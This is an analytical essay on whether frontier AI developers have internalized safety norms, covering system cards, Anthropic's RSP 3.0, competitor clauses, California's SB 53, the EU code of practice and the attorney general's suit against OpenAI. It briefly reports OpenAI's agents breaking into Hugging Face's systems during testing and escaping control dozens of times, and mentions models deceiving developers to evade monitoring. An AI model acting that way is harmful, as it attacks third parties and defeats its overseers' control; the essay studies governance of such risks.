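Publishing a system card with each model is the closest thing the industry has to a visible routine, because anyone can compare the two release dates. Between March and July 2025, three large developers released models without publishing a card at the same time. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published the first model card for it about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card and said it would not publish one. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in late August.

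Google said its release was experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both companies were arguing about how the norm applied, and neither said developers should be free not to publish safety results. Like the American excuses over land mines, their explanations suggest that a norm exists, but not that the companies had internalized it. A company that published system cards out of habit would have had one ready, or at least would not have looked for an exemption.

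Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic also publicly criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without safety documentation. They wrote as individuals, and their employers had nothing to lose from criticism of a rival, so this is modest evidence that the industry enforces the norm. It does suggest that some researchers expect a system card from any serious competitor.

The evidence for 2026 comes from particular releases, not a full count. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account of the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reports that in February OpenAI published a safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz was already preparing a review of the GPT-6.2 system card in the week OpenAI released the models, according to *AI #195*, an issue of his newsletter.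 The leading developers may well have become more punctual. But California has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model since January 2026, so a system card on release day is now weaker evidence of habit than it was in 2025.

### Two disputes in February 2026

On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

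A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that further evaluations by Google had confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and that people had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

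That inference is plausible, though Google did not confirm it. The dispute doesn't depend on the inference, because Google's own rule is about performance, which had more than doubled. A developer can raise a model's score a great deal by letting it reason for longer, without changing the underlying model. The best defence of Google is that skill at abstract puzzles isn't a dangerous capability, and that staff may have run the relevant tests and kept the results private. In that case, Google followed the norm of testing but fell short on disclosure.

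OpenAI's dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Critics read the Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards at that level against misalignment, meaning the model itself pursuing aims its developer doesn't want. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It replied to critics that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

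Both disputes appear to be application contestation, since Google and OpenAI accepted that their frameworks bound them. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would expect such disputes when a duty to act is vague, and a robust norm can survive them. OpenAI's reply is the more worrying of the two because it made a duty depend on a condition that OpenAI couldn't test for. If nobody can establish that a model has long-range autonomy, the duty never has to apply. This resembles Schmidt and Sikkink's covert validity contestation, although one ambiguous sentence is much weaker evidence than several years of secret legal memos. The case would be stronger if a company repeatedly found such readings just before launches.

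Precise wording makes this kind of reading harder to defend. In August 2025 xAI published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model meant for coding. Gallagher objects that a loss of control is, if anything, more likely with models that carry out tasks on their own. Anyone could see the conflict because xAI had published a numerical threshold, whereas Google and OpenAI had used qualitative terms. The disputes over their wording ended without a ruling because no independent body exists to make one.

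### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic made the largest change to any framework in 2026. In February it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the commitment to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. That month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

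Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the change to *Time* by saying that it did not make sense to keep unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". His colleague Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that crossing certain thresholds would have forced a commercially devastating slowdown, and that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He said he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under that pressure.

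Karnofsky's account is unusually good evidence because it comes from an insider and is unflattering. It suggests that Anthropic's staff took the old policy seriously, since a rule creates no pressure if everyone expects to ignore it. It also suggests that they had not internalized the norm of holding a model back. If that norm had been automatic, they would have been sorry to find that a model had crossed a threshold, but they would not have had to resist the temptation to conclude that it hadn't.

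Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted something like this in July 2024. They argued that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. Anthropic dropped the duty as it was coming close to binding. That timing fits their argument and, by the reasoning of the previous section, points towards calculated compliance.

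Anthropic also took on new duties, which it would have had little reason to do if it were simply trying to reduce its obligations. It now publishes Risk Reports, which give detailed arguments about how dangerous its current models are, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with target dates. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with a commitment to outside audits but asked it to restore the pledge to pause. In October, Zvi reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR had questioned the methods of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic would probably have preferred a less critical reviewer if it had only wanted a favourable verdict.

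One Roadmap goal shows how the new duties differ from the old pledge. In February Anthropic said it would build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company compared an automated system with its bounties on biological weapons and declared the goal met on 6 October, nearly three months early. The work is useful, and Anthropic published the goal before it knew whether it could succeed. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and missing a Roadmap target doesn't oblige it to stop anything.

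### Clauses about competitors

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided commitments to pause unilaterally, as Anthropic had. Some of the three cited what competitors might do. The institute's reviewers called this "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) said the finding suggested that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

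Clauses about competitors predate this retreat. From October 2024, a footnote in Anthropic's policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted them. The news story *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI had added a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

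In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI set conditions for adjusting its requirements in response to a competitor. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, acknowledge any adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The public acknowledgment is valuable because it would let outsiders count how often OpenAI used the clause. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the other conditions. A critic's review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, preferred the new version's structure but found that it didn't say how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

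A competitor can also affect a framework less visibly, by changing the baseline against which a company measures danger. Meta defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival has already released a model that gives the same help, Meta's model may fall below a threshold it would have crossed before that release. OpenAI avoids this problem for biological and chemical weapons by using a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline, a world without generative AI, is also fixed.

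SaferAI warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the whole industry. For example, three developers might each promise to be a little safer than the least careful of the others. If one then releases a model with poor safeguards, the other two can relax their own and still keep their promises, which would make everyone less safe.

### The versions in force in December 2026

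In early December 2026, OpenAI's published framework was apparently still the April 2025 version, whose announcement OpenAI linked to when it placed Astra at the Critical level in September. OpenAI doesn't seem to have finished the rewrite that Constantin reported in August, so it judged its most dangerous model yet by rules it had already decided to replace. This is a little awkward, but it's better than changing the rules halfway through the assessment.

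Anthropic was still working under the third version of its policy, which it had amended several times. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and to how the company reviews and redacts these reports. SaferAI had complained that companies revised their frameworks without logs or reasons. That makes it hard to tell a sensible correction from a retreat, and Anthropic's list now gives outsiders a place to start.

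Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models used only inside the company, and Meta published a more detailed document. These revisions came as legal deadlines approached, and Anthropic and OpenAI published separate documents to meet their legal duties. When OpenAI (2026) introduced its document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that went beyond the law.

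### Can a norm that depends on rivals be taken for granted?

Many internalized norms have exceptions. Doctors take it for granted that they should get a patient's consent, and that they needn't wait for it when the patient is unconscious and bleeding. This exception depends on facts about the patient. If hospitals instead required consent only as long as competing hospitals did, doctors would have to keep checking those hospitals' policies, and the norm could not become automatic.

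Clauses about competitors mean that a developer has to ask how far ahead it is and what its rivals have released before it obeys the norm of holding a model back. Finnemore and Sikkink's definition of internalization rules out this kind of debate. A company could still internalize a narrower norm, such as "hold back when the others do", but that norm would not help much with a rival that never holds back.

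Version 3.0 also differs from the disputes over Deep Think and GPT-5.3-Codex because it is open validity contestation. Anthropic argued that a single developer should not have to follow such a rule while others carry on, rather than claiming that a model fell outside the rule. Anthropic's defenders could answer that it rejected only the unilateral version of the norm. In the first half of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development. But no company offered to go first, and Future of Life Institute points out that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms.

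The developers mainly argue that one company stopping on its own would not make anyone safer. Anthropic says in its new policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

The strength of this argument depends on the kind of risk. In an invented example, a careless company's model brings a 2% chance of catastrophe in a year, and a careful company's model brings a 1% chance. If the danger is that someone uses a model to make a weapon, and anyone can get either model, an attacker will choose the more helpful one. The total risk is then about 2% whether or not the careful company pauses, so the developers are right in this case.

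If the danger is that a company loses control of its own model, each company adds to the total risk. If a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, its rival has a 2% chance, and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or just under 3%. The careful company can reduce this to 2% by pausing, even if its rival continues. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Another company's poor safeguards would not have justified relaxing the safeguards that failed in that test.

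The argument about losing influence is harder to assess. A developer that cares about safety may do more good at the frontier than behind it. But every developer can say this about itself, and the argument supports continuing at almost any level of risk. It would be more convincing if a company said in advance what evidence would persuade it to stop even if its competitors continued. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy came closer to this than version 3 does.

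A conditional rule can become unconditional over time. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but Britain, France and other countries reserved the right to use them against an enemy that used them first, so for decades the protocol in practice banned only first use. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 then banned their use under any circumstances, including retaliation. The analogy with AI is imperfect, because the threat of retaliation gave an enemy a reason to obey the ban, while a developer that lowers its safeguards in response to a careless rival does nothing to make the rival more careful. The convention also provided for inspectors, whereas nobody outside the company decides when the condition in a developer's clause has been met.

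The condition applies mainly to safeguards and to holding back. None of the clauses described here releases a developer from testing its models or publishing a framework because a rival has stopped doing so. Those two norms are more likely to become habits, at least at the three or four companies that already practise them, and they are also the least burdensome.

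## What laws and the EU code of practice show

The European Union's rules for the most advanced AI models began to apply in August 2025, and California, New York and Illinois passed their own laws over the following year. Finnemore and Sikkink would call this institutionalization. The new rules give developers another reason to publish frameworks and test models, but they also make motives harder to infer, since a company that publishes a framework today may be doing so only because it has to.

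### How California made the frameworks binding

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act made an existing industry practice compulsory. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

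The act applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Outsiders can't easily tell which models exceed the computing threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites public estimates from May 2026 that put only three models above it, all from OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic has also published a compliance document, so either the estimates miss some models or Anthropic chose not to wait until the law clearly applied.

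A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its model weights. The framework must address catastrophic risks, which the act defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer decides what to promise in the framework. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks.

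The developer must then comply with its own framework. Before 2026, a company that broke a promise in its framework risked embarrassment, but now it also risks a lawsuit. The developer must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information is enough. Every three months by default, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a nonpublic summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

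Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if someone dies or is hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

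Only the attorney general can sue for these violations, and the penalty for each is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger or a violation, and they can sue the company themselves if it retaliates. By early December 2026, there had apparently been no public enforcement action under SB 53.

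Because SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, it also gives them a reason to promise less. Phrases such as "may consider", which SaferAI criticized, are legally safer than firm commitments. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that a prosecutor would have difficulty proving what an ambiguous sentence in a company's framework required. A developer can also delete a commitment if it publishes the new version and its reasons on time. SB 53 therefore does little to support the norm of holding a model back, because a developer only has to do so if its current framework requires it.

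Anthropic and OpenAI keep their compliance documents separate from their older policies, and it is unclear whether the attorney general could enforce the older ones. The act's definition of a framework, "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk, seems to describe Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy well. Anthropic could argue that it published a different document to comply with the act. Either way, the act forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

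### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". CSIS explains that these duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and to others that the European Commission's AI Office designates. The Act requires the companies, in broad terms, to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

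The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance some other way.

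The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a signatory writes a framework, applies it to each of its most advanced models and reports the results to the AI Office. It must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the signatory cannot find suitable experts. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. The code therefore covers breaches in which nobody is hurt, most of which California's law does not require developers to report.

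The EU code of practice asks signatories for a "healthy risk culture", which comes close to requiring by regulation that they internalize safety norms. According to CSIS, the code gives basic whistleblower protections as examples of such a culture. It is much easier for an inspector to check whether those protections exist than whether engineers feel free to delay a launch.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these companies on 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far more than California's penalties. By early December the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short to judge how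 willing it is to use them.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and Mistral all signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are not on the Commission's list of signatories, and Meta refused to sign. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, as saying that the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan objected to the code and to European regulation more generally, but did not say that developers should be free to skip safety tests.

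Signing the EU code is a poor guide to a company's published practice. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded Meta, which did not sign, above both Mistral, which signed the whole code, and xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Mistral's grade may be a little unfair, because signatories write mainly for the AI Office and Mistral may have sent it documents that the reviewers never saw. Still, the comparison is a reason not to rely on counting signatures, as Responsible Care was.

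### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after amending it to resemble California's law. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) consider the convergence more important than the remaining differences. Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers follow their frameworks (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*).

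| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Most duties from January 2028 | Voluntary way of complying with a binding law |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the AI Office |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
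| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any | Optional, with the same disclosure | Annual audit | Required, with exceptions |

All of these rely on a published framework. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, defends this approach on the grounds that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a good reason for legislators to let developers decide what the framework contains, but it also means that outsiders can't use the laws to judge whether the contents are any good.

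The federal government has relied on promises instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. This makes the accord more useful than legal requirements for studying norms, because a company that hires a tough auditor under it can't be doing so for fear of a fine, though it might be trying to discourage Congress from passing a law. Two months after the signing, it was too early to expect much evidence either way.

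### Whether a law teaches a norm or replaces it

These laws are even weaker evidence of an internalized norm than most laws, because legislators copied so much from the developers. CSIS found that the bills that passed were modest and mirrored industry practice, while more demanding bills failed. It also found that many of the same companies, academics and campaigners helped shape the different rules. Treating twelve frameworks, three state laws and a European code as sixteen separate signs of a norm would count some of the same evidence several times.

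A law can still change what people believe. Britain made front-seat belts compulsory in 1983, and the share of drivers who wore them rose from about 40% to about 90% and stayed high. Many drivers probably now buckle up without thinking about the fine. SB 53 could work the same way if staff who write a risk summary every three months come to see it as a normal part of the job.

But a penalty can also weaken a norm. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where some parents collected their children late. Six centres introduced a small fine. Late arrivals there roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but once there was a price, they were willing to pay it. An AI developer that has to pay at most $1 million for breaking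 a promise could likewise start to see the promise as something it can pay to break.

The two effects lead to different conduct where the law does not apply. If developers are learning the norm from the law, they should keep doing the things it leaves out, and perhaps do more of them. If the law is replacing their conviction, their practice should shrink towards the legal minimum. SB 53 allows this comparison because it encourages some practices without requiring them, such as reporting incidents that involve smaller models. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incidents, but with the companies' names removed, which makes it less useful for this comparison.

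An early case came when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Jonathan Snow, a state homeland security official, told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI thought that only the law's category for deceptive models might apply, and doubted that it did. OpenAI published the details anyway and let outside investigators examine the incident.

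This disclosure went beyond OpenAI's legal duty, but the company had little hope of keeping the incident quiet. KQED reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. OpenAI has since voluntarily disclosed other incidents, and the ones no outsider had found are better evidence of a norm. California's attorney general says OpenAI has not publicly described many more.

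OpenAI said in May that its Preparedness Framework goes beyond the law, which gives outsiders a baseline for later comparison. If the extra practices remain in 2028, after several launches, that would be evidence that OpenAI has internalized them. If the framework has instead shrunk to match the compliance document, legal requirements have probably replaced the internal norm.

Developers' behavior would be most revealing if the laws no longer applied. The Trump administration wants Congress to pass a light federal law that overrides state laws, and SB 53 yields to federal law where the two conflict. A developer that kept publishing risk assessments after such an override would show that California's requirement had not been its only reason for doing so.

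### Developers' positions on regulation

Developers defend their clauses about competitors by saying that one company cannot safely hold back while others carry on. A law that binds all large developers removes much of that problem. A company that sincerely wants to hold back but fears its rivals should therefore welcome such a law, or at least say what kind it would accept.

In 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet lobbied against SB 53, California's AI safety bill, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025), and said they preferred uniform federal rules. Anthropic supported the bill. The worry about fifty different state laws is reasonable, and Anthropic's Jack Clark shared it. But no federal law was in prospect, so waiting for one meant leaving developers' safety frameworks voluntary. Supporting the bill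 required fairly little of Anthropic, since it already published a framework and system cards.

The history of audit requirements is more informative. In July 2025 legislators amended SB 53 to require annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, then removed the requirement before the final vote. New York's legislators also dropped an audit requirement, which CSIS says met fierce opposition. Both laws kept the duty to publish, as one would expect if developers accepted the less demanding norm and resisted the more demanding one. Illinois is a partial exception because its audit requirement passed with some industry support, though the audits don't begin until 2028.

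OpenAI has changed its position more than once. According to CSIS, OpenAI called in 2023 for governments to license the most powerful models. Two years later it lobbied against a law that mostly required publication. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen that law. The blogger Goryachev writes that OpenAI gave the Hugging Face incident as its reason and called its approach "reverse federalism", meaning relying on state law while no federal law exists.

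OpenAI made the request after its worst safety failure, when legislators were already holding hearings and stricter rules looked likely. The incident may well have persuaded people at OpenAI, but a company that cared only about its own interests would also have wanted a say in those rules. OpenAI has taken three positions in three years, which looks more like a response to the political situation than a norm it takes for granted. The request would be stronger evidence of such a norm if it had come before the incident, or if OpenAI now supported specific duties that would slow its own work.

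### California's November recommendations

OpenAI and its rivals may soon have to take a position on such duties. After the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws and asked four outside experts for advice. He published their recommendations on 18 November 2026. Under the recommendations, the state itself would set baseline standards, and companies would need independent testing during training and development as well as at release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

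Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists further proposals. Developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and more kinds of incident would count. They would have to show that they can shut a model down in an emergency, and state officials could order a shutdown if a company refused to act. Developers would also disclose how much computing power they spend on automating AI development. Contractors and former employees would gain the whistleblower protections current staff have. The state would also license auditors and might assign them to companies.

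Some of this revives Senate Bill 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 after several large developers opposed it. That bill would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. In an analysis covering events through June 2026, CSIS wrote that the shutdown idea had lost support, since none of the newer state bills included it. Five months later the governor was promoting it. A few alarming incidents had changed the politics much faster than habits inside a company could be expected to change, which is another reason not to use the date of legislation to judge when companies internalized a norm.

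The recommendations are not law, and legislators could not introduce bills based on them until 7 December. SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safeguards and then keep to them. The experts proposed that the state set the standards, choose the auditors and hold the power to shut a model down, which suggests they may have doubted that developers would design safeguards and keep to them as a matter of course.

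### The suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, two days before Newsom published the recommendations, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He accuses it of knowingly developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and of misleading the public about how carefully it did so. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure counts losses of control that OpenAI reported, not confirmed attacks on other companies.

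Bonta sued under two older, more general laws. One, California's Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisances, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a large number of people. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that he is asking for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

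SB 53 is not one of the two legal grounds, although it allows far larger penalties per violation and forbids developers from breaking their own frameworks. Its narrow definitions may have made it less useful, because the attack on Hugging Face injured no one and did not clearly pose a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. Bonta could still argue that OpenAI broke SB 53, since the Unfair Competition Law covers practices that are unlawful under other statutes. He accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies" but doesn't say whether he means the Preparedness Framework.

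OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had worked constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. In a statement to the Associated Press, he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on any of Bonta's claims.

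The suit is a strong third-party reaction in Zimmermann and Deitelhoff's scheme. A government has treated careless testing as a wrong against the public even though no specific rule clearly covered it, which suggests that the norm of careful testing has support outside the industry. The suit shows much less about OpenAI's own convictions. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta blames the attack on a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. He is in effect accusing OpenAI of never having internalized the norm, but he is also its opponent in court.

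Pusateri answered that other developers had the same problem and that OpenAI was taking it seriously. He did not claim that OpenAI was free to test its models however it liked. This suggests he accepted that a norm exists, or at least knew that his audience did.

The suit also makes disclosure riskier for OpenAI. Bonta built part of his case on incidents that OpenAI had disclosed, and he complains that the company gave his investigators little beyond published material and redacted messages. OpenAI's lawyers now have a reason to advise against disclosing any incident that the law does not require it to report. If OpenAI still keeps publishing incidents that nobody outside the company has discovered, that will be hard to explain as calculated compliance.

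## Whether safety work has become a profession

A company can rewrite its safety framework in a few weeks, much faster than it can change what its staff think they ought to do. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, professionals keep the values they were trained in when they change employers. If the people who test AI models for dangerous capabilities have become a profession, the norm of testing could outlast any particular policy or chief executive.

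Professional values can also block a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how economists at the World Bank resisted projects to meet basic human needs because they couldn't quantify many of the costs and benefits, and so couldn't justify the projects as "good economics". Ecologists working on the cleanup of the Mediterranean persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. Many senior people at AI developers trained as machine learning researchers, in a field that mainly rewards building better models, so it matters whether safety staff have a professional identity of their own.

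In their 1983 essay *The iron cage revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell ask why organizations in the same field become so similar. Governments can force them to conform, and organizations that are unsure what to do may copy others. Professions can also make them similar because, as Talking About Organizations' *Institutional Isomorphism* explains, people who share an education and a professional network lead their organizations towards whatever their profession considers the state of the art. Any of these pressures could have produced twelve similar safety frameworks, but only professional values would give staff a reason to keep testing if the law lapsed and competitors stopped.

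Established professions usually have shared training, credentials, a code of conduct, control over some type of decision, and protection for members who refuse to go along with a bad decision. In the European Union, for example, a manufacturer can't sell a batch of medicine until a "qualified person" with the education and experience required by law has certified it. The qualified person is often the manufacturer's own employee, but a manager who wants the batch shipped can't certify it instead.

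### Training without a licence

AI safety researchers have some shared training. MATS, a programme based in Berkeley, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months, and Anthropic runs paid fellowships. These programmes are closer to apprenticeships than to medical school. Many participants apply because they already worry about catastrophic risk, so it is hard to say how much the training shapes their values.

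Safety researchers also move between organizations a lot. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Beth Barnes left OpenAI and later founded METR. In 2025 Tomek Korbak, then at the AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni, then at the evaluator Apollo Research, led an influential paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models. By 2026 both worked at OpenAI. DiMaggio and Powell would expect a norm to spread through this sort of network.

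The network of people who work on AI safety is small enough to create conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* bars external reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company, or a relative, romantic partner or housemate who works there. Accounting firms have similar rules about financial interests and family, but they rarely need one about housemates.

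Anthropic's rules for reviewers are the beginnings of a code of conduct, but they apply only to people Anthropic selects. The Association for Computing Machinery has a general code of ethics, but a programmer can ignore it and keep working. Safety researchers need no licence, and a licensing exam would be hard to design. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is difficult to learn much from a test of a model beyond the specific setting of that test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, described the testing of more autonomous systems as "a mess."

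The nearest thing to a professional association is the Frontier Model Forum, but its members are companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a report on safety frameworks, the Forum describes many shared practices. For example, members typically use one threshold to identify a dangerous capability and another to decide whether safeguards have made release acceptable. The Forum leaves open whether the baseline for measuring risk should be fixed or depend on competitors. A professional body might settle such a question for its members, or at least recommend an answer. Because the Forum's members are employers, a researcher is also unlikely to go there with a complaint about her own company.

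### Who can stop a release

Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes. Under the policy's third version, this officer approves decisions to develop or release a model, reviews major contracts and interprets the policy. The chief executive and the officer together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether Anthropic can proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the Risk Report only when a comparison with other developers' risks is a major part of the case for proceeding.

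On paper this is close to a veto, since both people have to approve. The policy does not specify what happens if they disagree. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief scientist, took on the role in 2024, according to AI Productivity. As a founder, he can probably refuse the chief executive more easily than a hired compliance officer could, but as chief scientist he also shares responsibility for producing the models he might have to stop.

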